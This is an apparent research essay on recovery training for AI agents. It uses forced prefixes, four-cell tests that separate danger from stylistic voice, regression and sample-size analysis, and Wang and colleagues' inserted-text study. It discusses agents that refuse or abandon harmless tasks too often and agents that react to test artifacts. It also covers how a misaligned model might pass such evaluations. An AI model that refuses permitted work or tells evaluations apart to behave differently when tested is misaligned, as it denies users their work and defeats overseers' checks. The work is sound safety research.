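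The danger in these tasks comes from the user, and the right response is to stop. In the backup example, the user's request is legitimate, so the agent should still free some space. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that a single safety score can teach an agent to refuse too often. A trainer who reuses ReDiR's procedure for the backup agent would therefore need safe actions that continue the task, such as rereading the configuration file and looking for something else to delete.

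### Preparing the backup episode

The developer can combine these methods, starting with the server and then working on the text. The steps to replay are:

- build a test server that really has the nightly job, the configuration file and the only copy of the backups;
- run every forced command through the agent's normal parser and executor, and save the outputs it produces;
- confirm that the backups still exist at the splice point and that nothing the agent can look up contradicts the history;
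- take a snapshot there, and start all eight continuations from it.

The policy should then rewrite the parts that an agent would write:

- have it reword the reasoning in each forced turn, keeping the mistaken belief that the directory is clutter;
- let it choose its own form for the commands, such as its usual options and file paths, and run any changed command again;
- leave tool outputs and the configuration file as the server produced them;
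- reject a version in which the policy notices the backups or adds a doubt.

Resampling a turn in context would match the policy's usual outputs more closely than rewording it. But each new command can change the context for the next turn, so the developer would have to resample and execute one turn at a time.

The next job is to strip out anything that appears only because someone prepared the episode:

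- remove hidden tags, message identifiers and any steering instruction;
- rename files and accounts that give the exercise away, such as a user called "hazard-test";
- clear leftovers from the setup, including the developer's own shell history;
- keep grading data and snapshot names out of the agent's reach, as *Occamy-1.0* also requires.

The developer should compare the raw request for a forced episode with one from an ordinary rollout, since a transcript viewer may hide differences between them. Where possible, the developer should also save and reload ordinary episodes in the same way as forced ones, so that any trace the process leaves appears in both.

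Finally, the training software should log:

- who wrote each turn, and which version of the policy if it was the policy;
- the exact tokens, their log-probabilities and the mask, along with the position of the splice point;
- the fingerprint of the server's state before and after replay;
- whether a failed episode was the agent's fault or came from a broken tool, a timeout or the grader.

Recording the author of each turn also helps keep forced turns out of the loss. Agent training code often masks by role, excluding user messages and tool outputs and training on everything in the agent's turns. Forced turns have the agent's role too, so this rule would include them. Verma's guide, *What Broke & Why*, recommends building the mask segment by segment as the software assembles the episode, then checking that it is as long as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and leaves at least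 one token to train on. A mask that mistakenly includes every forced turn in the loss would pass all three checks, so the developer still has to confirm that the forced tokens contribute no gradient.

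## Testing which cue the trained model follows

A carefully prepared prefix can still carry cues that the developer did not notice, so the developer also has to test which cues the trained agent responds to. Held-out prefixes from the same source cannot show whether the agent is responding to the danger or to the unfamiliar style, because the two still occur together. The test needs a dangerous and a harmless version of each scenario, each written both in the policy's own style and in a different one, for four versions in total. It also needs some hazards that the agent reached without a prefix.

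### Building the four versions

In the backup example, the developer can vary the danger without changing the agent's turns. In the dangerous version, the configuration file shows that the nightly job writes the only backups to the large directory. In the harmless version, the same line names a different directory, and the large one holds temporary files that the software can recreate. In both versions the agent opens the file, then uses the same words to call the large directory clutter and say it will delete it. Any difference in what the agent does next must come from what it read on the server. When the danger is in the agent's own words, such as a plan to steal data, an exact match is impossible, so the developer has to write a harmless plan that is as similar as possible.

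To vary the voice, the developer has the policy and a foreign author each reword the same draft of the forced turns. Both versions should be reworded because rewording itself leaves traces. In the replaced-reply test by Wang and colleagues, several models were slightly more suspicious of paraphrased replies and of imitations of another model's style than of plain replacements.

One of the foreign styles in the test should be that of whoever wrote the training prefixes. An agent may have learned to react to one developer's clipped sentences, and a test that uses only another model's text would miss that. A second foreign style, new to the agent, shows whether the habit is more general. In the same experiment by Wang and colleagues, which of six other models had written the replacement made little difference to a given model, but training on a single author's prefixes could change that.

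The checks on the rewrites can follow theirs for meaning, length and where the text is cut off. Their instructions also banned ellipses, dashes and any other punctuation that would mark the cut. Rewrites of an agent's turn must also keep its command and facts. The developer then has a separate model describe, from each version, what the agent is about to do and why. If any version fails, the developer should drop the scenario from all four cells so that they still contain the same scenarios. The likelihood and classifier measurements should confirm that the own-voice version resembles the policy's ordinary turns and that the foreign version does not.

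The state of the server is the best basis for scoring, because a judge who reads the transcript may react to its style. If the directory still exists at the end of a dangerous episode, the agent has avoided the harm, and a judge only has to check that it told the user why. In a harmless episode, an agent that checks the directory's contents before deleting it has done well, so the check does not count as a needless recovery.

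The prompt should not mention inserted text. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text, its resistance to text that went against its preferences rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. Questions about authorship should go in a separate copy of the episode.

### Hazards the agent reaches by itself

A prefix written in the model's own style is still forced on the model and may contain other artifacts that act as cues. The developer therefore also needs hazardous situations that the trained agent has reached through its own actions. Resampling one turn at a time can produce these with a manageable amount of compute. The developer saves a snapshot just before the harm and runs several continuations from it.

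Research on simulated robots shows how much starting states can matter. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained policies to walk while a separate recovery controller took over whenever the robot left a region of safe poses. The controller had learned from randomised starting poses meant to resemble a learner's failures. They point out that testing the controller on such poses covers only states the designer chose. A learning robot can get into states the designer excluded, such as lying face down.

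They therefore recorded the states in which the robot left the safe region and restarted the controller from each one. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the controller prevented a fall in 91.3% of the exits made by a policy trained with their full method, but only 70.4% of those made by a policy trained without the component that imitates the controller's successful recoveries. The controller was the same in both cases, so its success rate depended on which policy had left the safe region. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on two other robots the rates differed by less than half a percentage point. The experiment also compares only the two policies' exits, so it does not measure how misleading the designer's poses would have been.

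A second experiment compared three recovery controllers on a simulated two-legged walker. Daneshmand and colleagues first tested each controller from 200 states in which an unassisted walker was about to fall. The controllers prevented the fall in 97%, 72% and 58% of these states. A full training run had about 9,600 falls with the best controller and 38,000 with no controller. The other two raised the number to about 120,000 and 116,000. The test on states the walker had reached predicted whether a controller would help, but the reward the controller had earned in its own training did not.

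Even that test missed falls in episodes where the controller never took over. These made up 61% of the falls in earlier runs with a badly calibrated trigger, although the best controller had passed the test. Similarly, an agent can recover well from a snapshot taken just before harm would occur and still do harm because it usually passes that point without pausing. The developer should therefore also run whole episodes and count how many end in harm.

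Language models can show a similar discrepancy. Kumar and colleagues found that gains on a fixed set of first attempts did not carry over to new first attempts by the model.

### The regression and the model before training

A logistic regression can estimate the effect of each cue. It models the log-odds of recovery, log(p / (1 − p)), as

β₀ + β₁D + β₂F + β₃DF + uᵢ.

D is 1 if the scenario is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. F is 1 for foreign voice and 0 for own voice. β₁ is the effect of danger in own-voice text, and β₂ is the effect of foreign voice in a harmless scenario. The interaction coefficient β₃ is the amount by which one cue's effect changes when the other is present, so the effect of foreign voice in a dangerous scenario is β₂ + β₃. The term uᵢ accounts for some scenarios making recovery easier in all four versions. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio,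 the factor by which the cue multiplies the odds of recovery.

The developer should run the model from before training on the same scenarios, because it may already have reacted to voice. The developer then adds a variable T, set to 1 for the trained model, to the regression, along with its products with D, F and DF. The sum of the coefficients on TF and TDF is how much training changed the effect of foreign voice in dangerous scenarios.

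Training can change the policy's style, so text in the trained model's style may differ slightly from what the model wrote before training. Ideally, each model should get prefixes in its own style. Ordinary training can also change how often a model recovers. Comparing the trained model with a third model, trained for just as long but without forced prefixes, shows how much of the change came from the prefixes.

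### A worked result

Suppose the trained agent recovers at these rates:

| | Foreign voice | Own voice |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 95% | 60% |
| No danger | 20% | 2% |

A developer who tested only prefixes like those in training would see a 95% success rate. The 35-point gap in the top row is the part of that success that depends on the voice. Text in deployment will be in the agent's own voice, so a better forecast is that 40% of hazards will end in harm, eight times the 5% rate in the training-style test.

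The 18-point gap in the bottom row shows the drawback of the same habit, since the agent abandons one harmless task in five after text in a style unlike its own. The 58-point gap in the own-voice column is more encouraging because it shows that the agent also responds to danger when style gives no cue, although it may have done so before training.

Foreign voice multiplies the odds of recovery by 12.7 in the dangerous scenarios (from 1.5 to 19) and by 12.3 in the harmless ones. Because these effects are nearly equal, the interaction is close to zero (odds ratio 1.03), so the interaction term alone does not show that voice has a large effect in both rows. A large positive interaction would point to an agent that recovers mainly when text is both foreign and dangerous, which is one of the rules that the count of training episodes could not exclude.

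How much training helped depends on how often the earlier model already recovered. If it recovered from 30% of hazards in both kinds of text, training added 65 percentage points for foreign text and 30 for the agent's own, so a little under half of the improvement carried over to the agent's own text. If it already recovered from 58% of hazards in its own text, training added only 2 points there and did almost nothing for deployment.

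Now suppose the agent recovers from only 45% of the hazards it reached by itself. Its own wording is present in both cases, so something else must explain the further 15 points. These hazards may be harder, because the agent has already overlooked the configuration file once, or preparing the forced episodes may have added another cue. To find out, the developer can save the agent's own histories, reload them through the software that prepares forced prefixes, and run the continuations again. If the agent recovers more often from the same text, the preparation is adding a cue.

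### How many cases the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For 95% and 85%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 = 137, or about 140 cases per cell. The gap between 95% and 60% would need only about 20, and a gap between 95% and 90% about 430. Comparing the voice gap before and after training involves four rates instead of two, so it takes roughly twice as many cases per cell as measuring one gap of that size.

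The formula assumes independent cases, which in practice means different scenarios. Seven continuations from each of 20 prefixes give 140 results, but if half of the variation in outcomes is between scenarios, these results estimate a cell's recovery rate no more precisely than 35 independent cases would. Using the same scenarios in every cell makes the estimated gaps between cells more precise, because differences between scenarios partly cancel.

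Hazards that the agent reached by itself will usually be the smallest group. If the agent recovers from all 20 hazards in a group of that size, its true failure rate on such hazards could still be as high as 14%.

### The closest existing experiment

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a rephrasing study with nearly the same design, using everyday preferences instead of danger. Each tested model wrote texts for and against the option it preferred, and four other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) reworded them without changing the position. Testing five versions of each text in three places in the conversation gave 19,543 trials for Opus 4.5.

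For Opus, an opposing position multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7, compared with 4.7 for foreign voice. Resistance depended far more on content than on voice. An opposing position multiplied the odds that Opus moved away from the text by 32.4, while the estimated effect of voice varied with the regression used. A regression without the uᵢ term, which instead allowed for repeated questions by widening the margins of error, gave an odds ratio of 1.6. Adding the term reduced the ratio to about 1.07, with an interval that included 1, or no effect. Wang and colleagues prefer the regression with the term because some questions provoke more resistance than others in every version.

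Both figures for voice apply only to texts that already supported Opus's preference. The effect on opposing texts matters more for recovery. Adding the interaction term gives an odds ratio for that effect of about 1.04 in the first regression and 0.80 in the second. Neither suggests that foreign wording made Opus more likely to leave a course it disagreed with.

The table gives odds ratios for resistance in all eight models, from the regression without the uᵢ term. The last column combines the published coefficients for voice and interaction.

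| Model | Opposing position, own voice | Foreign voice, supporting text | Foreign voice, opposing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.4 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-coder | 7.9 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
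| DeepSeek V3 | 7.8 | 1.15 | 0.84 |

Content had a much larger effect than voice in every model, and the small effect of voice varied in direction. Gemini 3 Flash resisted opposing text less when the wording was not its own, and its resistance fell by 21 percentage points for answer openings that GPT-4o-mini had reworded. In detection, it responded only to the position, unlike the Claude models.

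Another result links resistance to content. Wang and colleagues asked Opus each question seven times and grouped the questions by how consistent its answers were. Resistance rose steeply with consistency, but detection hardly changed. In single trials, too, one often occurred without the other. When text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus resisted without flagging the text in 25% of trials and flagged it but went along with it in 11%, so a detection test cannot replace a test of recovery.

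The study does not establish what recovery training does. The questions were about matters such as games and gardens, where a model can return to its usual preference. It is also unknown whether any of these models had trained on recoveries in which a foreign voice and danger occurred together. Without such training, there is little reason to expect a model to change course because of voice. The results are most useful as a baseline. If a similar model showed a large voice effect after recovery training, the training would be the first cause to consider.

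The voice comparison is also slightly confounded, because only the foreign versions had been rewritten. Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8% in the test on ethics and AI misconduct, a subject closer to danger, but that test varied the position and placement of the text, not its voice.

The same paper's transcripts of agent misconduct cover only one of the four cells, dangerous text in a style unlike the model's own. Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would struggle to pass this evaluation consistently, because it would have to recognise inserted misconduct reliably, always object to it, and never object to misconduct it had begun itself. An agent that had learned to recover only after foreign text would do the same without intending to deceive.

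### Judging a published result and choosing a remedy

Anyone reading a claim that training taught a model to recover should ask:

- who wrote the prefixes in training and in the test, and how probable they were under the policy compared with its own turns;
- how often the model recovered from dangerous text in its own voice, and from hazards it had reached without forced text;
- how often it abandoned a harmless task after foreign text;
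- what these rates were before training, and after equally long training without prefixes;
- how many different scenarios and training runs the figures rest on.

If a paper reports only how often a model recovers from prefixes it did not write, even a high recovery rate could mean that the model is responding to the prefixes' style rather than their unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues provide more useful evidence by testing models on their own unsafe reasoning, but they do not vary style and safety separately.

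The pattern of results also suggests what to change in training.

| Result | Likely reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High recovery in both voices and on unaided hazards, with few needless recoveries | The agent responds to danger | Keep the recipe and repeat the test after further training |
| High recovery from foreign hazards, low from own-voice ones | It relies on style | Have the policy reword or resample the dangerous prefixes |
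| Frequent recovery after harmless foreign text | It treats foreign text as a warning | Add harmless foreign prefixes, then check that recovery from real danger has not fallen |
| High recovery from own-voice prefixes, low from unaided hazards | The prefixes carry another cue, or the unaided hazards are harder | Remove traces of preparation, vary the splice point and train on the agent's own failures |
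| Low recovery from every kind of hazard | It has not learned to recover | Check that groups contain both successes and failures, and move the splice point earlier if they nearly all fail |
| Frequent recovery after harmless text in both voices | It is too cautious | Add harmless tasks that earn a reward only if the agent finishes them |

Several of these results can occur together. The agent in the worked example needs training on both dangerous prefixes in its own style and harmless prefixes in a different style. Adding only the harmless ones would reduce its needless recoveries but might leave the 40% failure rate unchanged.

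For failures on unaided hazards, the replay method of Zhang and colleagues works if the agent fails often enough to supply examples. Another option is on-policy distillation, which *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested with a teacher that had learned about safety during its initial training and a student of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. The distilled student gave much lower probabilities to five harmful words at the points where the original student had written them. The teacher also strongly suppressed these five words, so they are a favorable test of the method, and avoiding a harmful word is much easier than noticing an endangered backup. The method is also vulnerable to the prefix trap that Liao and colleagues describe.

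After any change to the training recipe, the developer should repeat the test with new scenarios. Repeatedly adjusting the recipe against the same scenarios would favour one that happens to suit them or a cue they share.
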